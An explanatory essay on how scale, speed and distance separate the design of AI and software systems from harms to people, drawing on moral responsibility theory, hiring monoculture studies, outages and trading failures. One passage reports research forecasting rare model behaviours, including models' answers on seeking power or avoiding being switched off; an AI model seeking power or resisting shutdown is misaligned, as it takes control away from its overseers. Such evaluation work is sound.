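# Scale, speed and distance between the design of AI systems and their effects on people

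## What separates the design of an AI system from its consequences?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer systems that carry out tasks that would require intelligence from a person, such as recognising an image or predicting a risk. Most current systems use machine learning, in which developers fit a model to a large set of examples instead of writing out rules. A model is a mathematical procedure that turns inputs into outputs. Designers settle much of a system's behaviour before anyone uses it, and the results affect other people, often years later and in another place. This separation makes it harder to say who should answer for a harm, and harder for the designers to find out that it has happened.

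### One claim, from design to consequence

In an invented but ordinary case, a city benefits office handles 40,000 housing claims a year. Its software scores each claim from 0 to 100 on the estimated likelihood that it contains an error, and suspends payment on any claim that scores above 70 until an investigator has looked at it. A company in another city built the scoring model four years ago. Its staff picked an objective (predict which claims investigators would mark as wrong), trained the model on old case files from three other towns, set the threshold at 70, and tested the model on files held back from training. Each of these was a design decision, meaning a choice that people make before a system goes into use and that shapes how it behaves.

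The company that builds the system and supplies it to others is the provider, and the office that uses it on people is the deployer. Suppose a cleaner whose hours change from month to month files a claim. In the old files, uneven income often went with errors, so the system gives her claim a score of 74 and her payment stops. She falls behind on the rent. She and her landlord are both affected persons, though neither has seen the software. A caseworker can tell her the score but not where it came from, and nobody at the company hears of her.

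Four different things lie between the company's staff and the cleaner:

- Number: one design decision settles many cases. Whoever chose 70 chose it for all 40,000 claims.
- Speed: the system acts before anyone can look. Her payment stops the moment the score appears, and the investigator comes afterwards.
- Delay: people feel the harm, or discover it, long after the decision. Here four years have already gone by, and more time will pass before anyone able to change the model learns of the mistake, if anyone ever does.
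- Remoteness: the harm falls elsewhere, behind intermediaries. A contract, an office and a caseworker stand between the company and the cleaner.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2018) argued in *A study of the implications of advanced digital technologies (including AI systems)*, a draft for a Council of Europe committee on human rights, that considerable time and space may lie between the design of a system and the point at which people feel its consequences. Yeung attributed this separation to the ability of networked AI to operate at scale and to act on incoming data in real time. This seems right for space, since a network lets one model serve offices anywhere. It is less convincing for time, because real-time operation shortens the wait between a claim and the action on it. Years separate the designers from the cleaner because the designers fixed their choices in advance and the office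 went on using them.

The four do not always occur together, so it helps to keep them apart. Merel Noorman's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012, last revised February 2023) gives the example of a pilot who flies a drone from a ground station halfway around the world. The pilot is remote from the people below, but number and delay need not be involved. Noorman also retells a case from the computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn, which involved ordinary software and no machine learning. A programmer wrote code to move an X-ray device up and down a pole to whatever height a technician entered, but did not allow for a patient being in the way. Later a technician set the device to tabletop height while a patient was still underneath, and it crushed the patient. That harm was delayed and remote, and it fell on one person. A third example, which Noorman takes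 from Batya Friedman, a researcher on computing and human values, is almost the opposite. A programmer released a computer worm, a piece of code that copies itself, onto the internet as an experiment, and it spread much faster than he had expected. Only number and speed separated his design from its effects, since there was no office or contract in between.

When these separations combine, their effects tend to multiply. The benefits office takes in about 10,000 claims in three months. If the first complaint takes three months to reach someone at the company, a flaw in the system could affect all 10,000 claims before anyone there knows about it. The same flaw would harm fewer people if the system processed claims more slowly or if complaints reached the company sooner.

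### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Three words for answering for a harm often stand in for one another, and they should not.

Moral responsibility means being open to praise or blame for an outcome, or having a duty to prevent it. Yeung separates historic responsibility, which concerns past conduct, from prospective responsibility, which concerns the duties that come with a role. Before any claim went through, the company's staff already had a duty to ask whether files from three other towns were a fair guide to a new city, but the question of blame could arise only once something had gone wrong.

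Accountability is narrower. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, gave the standard definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the institutions of the European Union. He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, and says transparency alone is not enough. A company that publishes a technical description of its model has informed the public, but no particular body has to scrutinise it. In the invented case, the office presumably answers to the city council and the company answers to the office under their contract, but no forum requires the company to explain its conduct to the cleaner.

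Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology whose work from the 1990s Noorman summarises in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saw a tension between liability and accountability. Establishing liability means finding someone to blame and to pay, and once that person is found, everyone else is excused. Accountability, in her view, extends to everyone who had a part in the outcome. Liability also does not always require fault. Yeung points out that responsibility for human rights violations is strict, so a victim who establishes the violation need not prove that anyone was careless.

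The three can therefore apply to different people, or to nobody. A court might order the office to compensate the cleaner even though no one there behaved badly. A data scientist who knew that the old files were a poor match might deserve blame but never be questioned.

### What distance does to the conditions for blame

Causing a harm is not enough to make a person blameworthy for it. Matthew Talbert, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, imagines someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion with no reason to expect one. That person caused the explosion, but blame looks doubtful. Noorman lists three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share:

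1. The person has a causal connection to the outcome, and usually some control over it.
2. The person knows of the possible consequences and is able to consider them.
3. The person is free to act otherwise.

Rudy-Hiller (2022), in *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, gives the usual list of conditions as only two, control and knowledge. The number of conditions matters little, but the longer list is more useful for designers because distance affects a person's causal influence and their freedom differently.

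Designers' responsibility is also hard to explain because they rarely do anything harmful directly. The person who typed "70" into a settings file could be responsible for the cleaner's unpaid rent only as an outcome of typing it. For such cases, Talbert reports the philosopher Carolina Sartorio's principle that an agent who is responsible for one thing is also responsible for what it causes, provided the agent meets the knowledge condition. This condition covers what the agent could and should have known, as well as what the agent knew.

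Neither time nor place appears in Sartorio's principle. A choice from four years ago in another city counts exactly as much as a choice at the counter this morning, provided that the causation and the knowledge hold up. Distance by itself excuses nobody. It can excuse a designer only by weakening one of the conditions. (A minority of philosophers would go further. Andrew Khoury holds that people are blameworthy only for the quality of what they will and never for outcomes, in which case a careless threshold is equally careless whether or not a cleaner ever loses her payment.)

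So which conditions does each separation weaken?

Distance mainly makes causation harder to trace. Noorman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credits Friedman with the point that distance in time and space can blur the causal connection between actions and events. The designers of an automated decision system determine in advance how it will decide, Noorman writes, and will rarely see what those decisions do to individuals, perhaps years later. Friedman's 1990 paper, *Moral Responsibility and Computer Technology*, is about the narrower subject of how to teach young people to use computers responsibly at a time of rising computer crime and piracy. In it, Friedman identifies physical and temporal distance as one of four features of computing that make responsible use harder. The others are the delegation of decisions to the computer, the early lack of social conventions, and cultural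 inexperience with new technology. It is reasonable to extend the point about distance to designers, but it remains an argument about how people relate to their actions, with no measurements behind it.

"Blur" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that a causal link is hard to trace or that it is weak. In the benefits case the link is hard to trace but strong, because the cleaner would have had her money if the threshold had been 75. Developers have some incentive to treat the two as the same. According to Noorman in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gotterbarn complained that developers can use their distance from the effects to deny any direct causal link to a malfunction, or plead that they were one member of a large team. The teamwork plea has some merit, because it is difficult to divide responsibility among many contributors, which philosophers call the problem of many hands.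 Distance may also weaken designers' concern for the people their systems affect, which is the worry behind the term "moral distance". That is a psychological claim, and it could be false even if everything above is true.

Delay mainly affects what designers can know about a technology's effects. People put technologies to uses that their designers did not foresee, and the longer a technology is in use, the more opportunity they have to do so. Yeung offers an extreme case from before computers, the fuels that powered the Industrial Revolution, whose effects on the climate became apparent only more than a century later. It would be odd to blame an early mill owner for failing to predict them. The company's staff, however, should have known that a model trained on old files may fit new claims badly, because this is a familiar problem in their trade. What designers should know also changes with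 experience. Friedman asked whether the programmer who released the worm was really negligent, given how new such code was then. Noorman remarks that this excuse would not satisfy anyone today.

In the four years between design and harm, the company could have checked its model again. A delay between the harm and its discovery is worse, because the harm continues while nobody who could stop it knows about it.

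The speed of AI systems can limit the freedom to act otherwise, at least for the people on the spot. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are we heading towards a post-responsibility era* (2022), a blog post on AI and morality, systems in use can operate at a speed and complexity that make human intervention impossible. People may still choose whether to use AI in the first place, but if that choice was justified, and neither negligent nor reckless, it may not be enough to make them genuinely responsible for a bad outcome. This reasoning leads some philosophers to speak of a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody meets the conditions for blame.

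The argument moves too quickly from a claim about the operators to a claim about everyone. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, starts from the same fact in its *Lessons Learned* and concludes that developers need to build in safeguards early, because people have to rely on them when a system acts too fast for anyone to respond. On that view, speed moves the freedom to act back to the design stage. The designers also had many more options than whether to use AI. Housing benefit payments don't have to stop within a second of a score. A two-day hold would have given a caseworker time to telephone the cleaner, but someone decided against it or never thought of it.

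Unlike the other factors, a large number of affected people makes it harder for designers to know each person but easier to predict the overall harm. The company's staff cannot know the cleaner or everyone else whose claims the model checks. But if their tests showed that the model wrongly flags 2 per cent of claims, they could expect, before the first day of use, that about 800 households a year would lose payments through no fault of their own. A clerk who decides claims one at a time has no such forecast. If anything, then, larger numbers increase what designers can fairly be held responsible for.

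### What is older than AI

All four separations existed before machine learning. A letter could carry an order to people its writer would never meet, and reach them weeks after it was written. A flaw in a factory's mould appears in every item cast from it. A bureaucracy applies rules drafted in the capital to towns the drafters have not visited.

Ordinary software widened the separation between design and consequences well before learned models became common. In several countries computers largely decide student loans, social benefits, tax returns and speeding fines. A speed camera applies the same rule to a driver rushing to hospital and a driver showing off. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described in 2002 how such systems moved responsibility within public offices, in an account that Noorman sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. "Street-level" officials used to apply the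 rules with some discretion, but responsibility passed to "system-level" ones, the managers and computer experts who turn law into code. The officials whom citizens still meet, like the cleaner's caseworker, have little power to change a decision, whether or not the system uses machine learning.

Learned systems do add to the distance between design and consequences. With ordinary code, someone wrote the rule, and a patient reader can find it. This system learned its rule against uneven income from the case files. Nobody at the company wrote it, and the staff may not know it is there. Some systems also keep learning in use, so their behaviour drifts away from what the designers tested.

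How predictable an AI system is depends on its surroundings as well as its software. Yeung compares a self-driving vacuum cleaner with a self-driving car. Both have the same basic architecture, in which designers set the overall purpose and the machine works out intermediate goals from what its sensors pick up. The vacuum cleaner is far easier to predict because living rooms are more stable than roads. A provider can therefore make a well-tested model less predictable without changing it, by selling it to an office whose claimants differ from those in the files used to develop it.

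The other addition is central updating, though ordinary web software has it too. A factory that corrects a mould changes only the items it makes from then on, whereas a provider that runs its model on its own servers can replace it overnight for every office. This is the one way in which networks bring designers closer to the consequences, because designers can correct a mistake everywhere as fast as they can spread one. Engineers who change ordinary code can list which rules they changed, but retraining a model can shift any score slightly, in ways that nobody can list in full. If the company retrains its model between the cleaner's claim and her appeal, her file may score 66 instead of 74, and unless someone kept the old version, no one will be able to show her why it scored 74 before.

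## How does scale turn one design decision into many consequences?

Scale is the number of people or decisions that one system, or one change to it, reaches. Its effect on harm begins with a multiplication:

expected harms = number of uses × failure rate

The expected number of failures is the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate, which is the share of uses that go wrong. The forecast of 800 wrongly suspended households in the invented benefits office came from this formula. A far safer system can still do more harm if enough people use it. At a failure rate of one in a million, the office would make one mistake every 25 years at 40,000 claims a year, while a service with 1.2 billion uses a week would make 1,200 mistakes a week.

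Services of that size exist. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, cites company figures that put OpenAI's ChatGPT at 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and more than 1.2 billion by December 2026. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini app has reached a billion monthly users and that Meta announced a similar figure for its assistant in autumn 2025. Monthly counts include people who came only once in four weeks, so they aren't directly comparable with weekly counts. All of these are counts of people, whereas exposure in the formula is the number of uses, which is larger still because one person may use a chatbot dozens of times a week.

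### What a clean test leaves open

The other half of the formula is harder to find out. Suppose a team runs n test conversations and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team can then ask how high p would have to be for a clean run to be a 5 per cent fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. So the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, p, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

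Ten thousand test conversations without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000. If 1.2 billion weekly users each had one conversation of the kind tested, that rate would mean up to 360,000 failures a week. To lower that limit to one failure a week, the team would need 3.6 billion tests without a failure.

The figure of 360,000 is a ceiling, and the true number could be zero. It applies only if every user has the kind of conversation that the team tested. If only one user in a hundred asks about doses of medicine, for example, the ceiling for that topic falls to 3,600. The tests also have to be independent, and 10,000 rewordings of the same fifty questions are not. They have to resemble what people really type, the grader has to recognise every failure, and the model has to stay the same after the test. When one of these last four conditions fails, the real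 ceiling is usually higher than the calculated one.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

The rule of three treats each test as a pass or a fail and ignores how close a pass came to failing, which is useful information when testing language models. A language model produces its text partly by chance, so the same query can get a harmless answer 999 times and a harmful one the next time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this property to forecast failures that had not yet appeared in testing. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they tested.

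Each query has an elicitation probability, which is the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A tester can estimate this by asking the same query many times and counting the bad answers, or calculate the chance of a particular answer directly from the model's word probabilities.

Most queries have a tiny probability of eliciting a bad answer, but a few have a much larger one, and those few usually account for most of the danger. Imagine 1,000 queries, of which 999 have a one-in-a-billion chance of a bad answer and one has a one-in-a-hundred chance. A test that asks each query once will find no bad answers about 99 times in 100. Yet a million conversations with the same mix of queries would produce about ten bad answers, nearly all from the one risky query. A developer therefore needs to know how bad the worst queries get as the number of queries grows.

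Jones and colleagues used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, to forecast the worst query in a large set from a small test. They converted each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. For a broad class of distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a nearly straight line once the scores are high enough. The team fitted a line through the ten highest scores in the small test and extended it. The score at which the line reaches a share of one in 90,000 is the forecast for the worst query among 90,000.

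To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for dangerous information on each of 19 subjects, made predictions from small samples, and compared the predictions with the remaining data. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 per cent of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, their forecasts for the worst query were that close 72 per cent of the time. Their forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. This difference matters more than overall accuracy because a forecast that is too low encourages a developer to release something unsafe. Their method also worked when models answered multiple-choice questions about whether to seek power or avoid being switched off.

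A factor of ten is still a wide margin for anyone deciding on a release, since a forecast of one in 1,000 would count as a success if the truth were one in 100. The line is also based on only ten data points, so an unlucky sample can tilt it. Most of the misuse tests measured the chance of one specific sentence because that takes little compute, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many wordings. In a smaller experiment with full answers, the forecasts were right three times in four about whether the worst query would produce a bad answer more than half the time.

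The method has two more serious limits. First, the test queries and the "deployment" queries came from the same source, whereas real users change their habits and attackers adapt. Developers can narrow that gap by drawing test queries from past use, which is called deployment simulation, but future queries may still differ. Second, the experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, while going from 900 queries to 1.2 billion means extrapolating by a factor of more than a million. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to such sizes with only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, since nobody has checked whether the line stays straight over that range.

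The overall risk can also be high without a single high-risk query. A million queries that each carry a one-in-a-million risk have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one bad answer between them. The team saw this effect in their own data.

### Small percentages of a very large number

Providers also measure rare events after release. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates that about 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. The post gives no head count, but with 800 million weekly users at the time, the percentages come to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. The two groups may overlap, so adding the numbers could count some people twice.

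These are estimates of distress among users, not of harm the model caused. Any population of 800 million includes many people in distress, and some of these users would have been in the same state, or a worse one, if they had never opened the program. To estimate harm, we would also need to know at least how often the model answers such people badly and how much difference a bad answer makes.

The error rate in the same post cannot be used to estimate how many bad answers people receive each week. OpenAI scored its new model at 91 per cent compliance with its own standards on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The company had picked those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Multiplying 1.2 million people by the remaining 9 per cent would therefore give a meaningless figure of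 108,000 bad answers a week.

Even the distress figures are uncertain. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where an accurate test can still flag more healthy people than sick ones. Unless the company corrected for such errors, a detector that wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 would account for 0.05 percentage points of the 0.07 per cent reported for psychosis and mania. The true figure could also be higher, because a detector misses some cases.

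The count also depends on how many people use the product. If the two percentages had stayed the same until December 2026, the number of people they represent would have grown by half because ChatGPT had 50% more users. Someone who saw only the head count might conclude that the product had become more dangerous.

### The same person, refused everywhere

The multiplication gives the number of harms but not who suffers them. Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants, and the same people apply to all ten. If the employers decide independently, one applicant in 1,024 is rejected by all of them. If they all use the same scoring model with the same threshold, half of the applicants are rejected by all of them. The average applicant receives five rejections in both cases, but in the second case the same half of the applicants receives all the rejections.

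Algorithmic monoculture is the use of the same or similar algorithms by many decision-makers. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan laid the theoretical groundwork for studying it in 2021. They described a common concern that if all employers or lenders share one algorithm, an applicant it scores badly may be locked out of the whole market. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that they did not explicitly endorse this concern. Their own argument was that employers who all adopt a common hiring algorithm can end up worse off as a group. The 2026 paper also retells the case of Kyle Behm, who was rejected for job after job and eventually learned that all the firms used one hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down for signs of a mental health condition.

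The best evidence on how often this happens to real applicants comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The games measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each employer, pymetrics trains a model to tell the employer's current staff apart from random people in the pymetrics database. It uses the model to recommend some applicants, and employers usually reject the rest.

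Four per cent of the people who applied to ten positions received no recommendation for any of them, which is more than chance would produce given how many applicants each position turned away. A few of these cases arose because 42 models served positions at more than one company. In most cases the models differed but used the same games. An applicant's results stayed on file for 330 days, so one poor session could count against them for most of a year.

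To show that this pattern is specific to employers that share a vendor, Bommasani and colleagues compared it with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented résumés to 108 large US firms. In that experiment, the number of applicants whom every firm ignored matched what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the invented résumés were designed to be equally appealing apart from traits such as race, sex and age, so the firms had little to agree about. Real applicants vary in quality, and ten careful human recruiters might also reject the same weak candidate.

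A second test partly answers this objection. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of them, so none of these people was unsuitable for every job. But someone applying to a plausible range of positions would have needed about 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below one in 1,000, compared with 10 if the models had been independent. The problem was also limited in reach, because most people in the data applied only once through pymetrics, and anyone could apply to employers that used another vendor.

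Using another vendor may help less with language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. If that trend continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes they make will more often be the same.

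The team then had 20 language models rank 60 résumés for 30 jobs. In their simulation, each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, almost every applicant would get an interview somewhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model instead, about 20 per cent got no interview. Some of those people may have been a poor fit, so not every exclusion was necessarily an error. The newest models in that experiment date from 2024. A follow-up, *Monocultural Biases* (September 2026), finds that language models share biases and that this leads to some groups being excluded from hiring at higher rates than others.

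A serious counterargument is that the number of vacancies does not depend on which software employers use, so when a shared model shuts one person out, someone else gets the job. Kim and colleagues also simulated a market in which each firm could hire one person and each person could take one job. Applicants who found work did best when every firm used the same model, because the favoured candidates received several offers and could choose among them. A shared model also reduced the advantage of people with the time to apply everywhere. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a match about twice as likely when firms shared a model, but about seven times as likely when they chose at random.

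These results show that monoculture is not always bad for applicants. But the average in the first result covers only people who found a job, so it leaves out the people critics of monoculture worry about. And if a model excludes someone for a bad reason, as apparently happened to Behm, another applicant's wider choice of offers does not correct the mistake.

### One change, everywhere at once

Shared systems can also fail many people at once. Two failures in November 2026 illustrate this, although they involved ordinary software and networks. Claudia Roda, who holds a UNESCO chair in AI and human rights, notes in *When nobody checks the work* that both followed routine changes and that nobody has linked either to AI.

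On 12 November Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, went down worldwide, along with other services that depend on it. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). About 430 million people use the Microsoft 365 suite. Users in more than 70 countries had problems, and some British hospitals cancelled operations.

The outage came from a defect in an update Microsoft had made four months earlier, in July, to the servers that direct traffic to its services. The company released the update in stages over several weeks and saw nothing wrong, and it then ran worldwide for more than three months. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports an executive's explanation of what happened next. Traffic from Teams, the company's messaging service, moved onto the same servers, as it sometimes does in normal operation, while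 nearly 14 per cent of the server capacity was out of use for an unrelated reason. The combined load triggered the defect. As servers failed, their traffic moved to others and overloaded those too, and a mechanism that should have contained the failure did not work.

So the July update put the same weakness into every region, where a single combination of circumstances could trigger it, but it did not cause the outage by itself. Three months of trouble-free use by hundreds of millions of people gave a misleading picture of the update's safety, because it tested the servers only under ordinary loads. Microsoft's own load tests had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, while the defect was worse on newer machines with more cores.

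The next day the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the country for more than four hours. A technician had installed a router, a device that directs network traffic, at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The router set off a flood of messages that disturbed radar and communications at 17 of the 22 centres that control high-altitude flights, according to WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*. The head of the FAA told Congress it was surprising that such a remote site had such a wide effect. The contractor, L3Harris, had carried out similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic. In FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, the FAA blames a bad installation and configuration, while L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two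 types of router. On either account, the local work disrupted flights nationwide because the sites shared a network, and Roda adds that the FAA's backup communications ran on it as well.

### Repairs and patterns

The same reach lets one repair help everyone who relies on a system. After the ground stop, the FAA switched off the suspect function on about 60 similar routers as a precaution, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. The October 2025 update to ChatGPT is a larger example. OpenAI, grading its own work against its own rules, estimates that one change to its default model cut the share of answers that fell short of its standards by 65 per cent in difficult conversations about mental health, and by about 80 per cent where users showed signs of emotional dependence. In a few weeks, no training course could change the conduct of all the human advisers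 needed to hold as many conversations.

Scale also makes a small improvement worth more. If a provider with 1.2 billion weekly uses lowers its failure rate from 3 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, it prevents 120,000 failures a week. A small office has much less to gain from the same work, and may reasonably decide it isn't worth the money.

However, a repair does not always undo a failure quickly. The standard remedy for a bad update is rollback, which means restoring the earlier version. Rolling back the code was not enough for Microsoft's engineers, who had to disconnect servers in batches, apply a fix and restart them. A repair can also introduce a new fault. A July fix for another problem had introduced the defect in Microsoft's servers, and the defect reached every region just as a good fix would have.

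Large numbers can also make a rare fault visible. Suppose a flaw in the benefits software wrongly suspends one claim in 10,000, always for someone with irregular hours. An office with 40,000 claims a year sees four such cases, and its staff will probably treat them as unrelated mistakes. A provider that serves a hundred offices of that size could see 400 and notice what the claimants have in common, but only if the offices report the cases to it. It also needs to know the total number of claims to work out how often the fault occurs.

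Pooling data across positions can also hide disparities. Across all positions in the pymetrics data, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants. The ratio of the two is 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold below which US guidelines treat a gap as a possible sign of discrimination. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, about one in ten fell below that threshold for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. The applicants who failed everywhere were hidden for the opposite reason, because each employer could see only its own decisions. Finding them required the vendor's combined records, which the researchers could access only until the end of 2025.

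## Can a person step in while a real-time system is acting?

A repair helps only after someone has stopped the system causing the damage. A real-time system acts on incoming data before anyone can look at it, so a person can step in only after the system has started acting. Human reflexes affect the length of this delay less than one might expect.

### Wiener's argument

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputed the common belief that people can interfere at any time with a machine they have made. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He was writing when learning machines were still playing draughts. He allowed that people can perhaps understand any machine they build eventually, but the machine may finish its task long before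 they do, so their criticism may come too late. He concluded that to prevent disasters, human understanding has to develop at the same pace as the machine's performance.

Wiener's second point has held up better. The power to change a machine's course is useless to people who lack the information to know when to use it. He compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they no longer sense the position of their bodies. In another of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory set for maximum output goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A bottle factory is slow enough for a person to step in, and the owner could have closed it in an afternoon if he had known he needed to.

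A rough formula, which is not Wiener's own, makes the argument easier to check against real cases:

harm before stopping ≈ actions per minute × harm per action × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose a shop's software mistakenly sends out 100 refunds of £20 every minute, which costs the shop £2,000 a minute. If the staff take ten minutes to notice, fifteen to agree on what to do and five to shut the software down, the shop loses £60,000. Halving the rate of refunds would save as much money as halving the time the staff take to respond. This calculation assumes that the pace stays constant, that every action does the same harm, and that the harm ends when the system stops, but each assumption can fail.

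The formula also shows that Wiener's first point is overstated. People can stop a machine without understanding it, provided they know that something is badly wrong. A passenger who pulls the emergency cord on a train doesn't need to know why the carriage is on fire. But stopping a working system by mistake is expensive, so people tend to hesitate until they understand what is happening, which lengthens the time to decide.

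### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software made unwanted share trades for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. The order is part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

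The software involved no machine learning. It was what Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, call a hand-coded system, one whose rules people write in code. It took in customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. The fault built up over nine years:

- In 2003 Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
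- In 2005 programmers moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete. Nobody tested the feature again.
- In July 2012 Knight released new code that reused the on/off signal for Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked.

When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server read the signal in the old way and kept sending small orders without counting how many had already gone through. From 212 customer orders, the software made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. On average, it made roughly 89,000 trades a minute and lost about $115 a trade, or $10 million a minute.

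The first warning came well before the 45 minutes began. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight's staff, mentioning the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff noticed almost at once that something was wrong, because they saw large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts.

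Deciding what to do took much longer. The account collected trades from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where these trades had come from. The monitoring screen raised no alarms and did not display the account's limit, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so engineers searched for the fault while orders kept going out. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg as well.

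Wiener's comparison with ataxia fits that morning closely, since Knight could disconnect the router but lacked usable information. But the engineers could have unplugged it without knowing what Power Peg was. At the average rate of loss, disconnecting it after five minutes would have kept the total to around $50 million. A rule written in advance ("if unexplained positions pass this figure, disconnect first and investigate later") would have given the engineers a basis for acting before they understood the fault.

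Knight had such a figure, a $2 million limit on the account, but no one had connected it to the software that sent the orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion. At the average pace, they would have passed $2 million in about a second. That is too fast for any person to step in, but a program could easily have compared the positions with the limit in that time.

The firm had also had a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but did not check whether others could send mistaken orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, in its first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the markets. Knight bore most of the cost, but other investors were affected too. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume while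 the price moved by more than 10 per cent, so some investors got worse prices than they should have and others got better ones.

### The pause that halted the Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) gives a long summary. This too was a failure of trading programs that followed set rules, with no sign that machine learning played a part.

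At 2:32 that afternoon, in an already nervous market, a large investment firm began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The firm used a program that sold at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. The same firm had once needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts, when it combined manual trading with programs that considered price and time.

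The instruction created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them, often to each other. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived. The program's own selling was therefore driving up the first factor in the formula, actions per minute.

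Between 2:41 and 2:45 the E-Mini lost more than 5 per cent. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in it for five seconds. According to CME Group, which owns the exchange, the price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades went through (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to climb.

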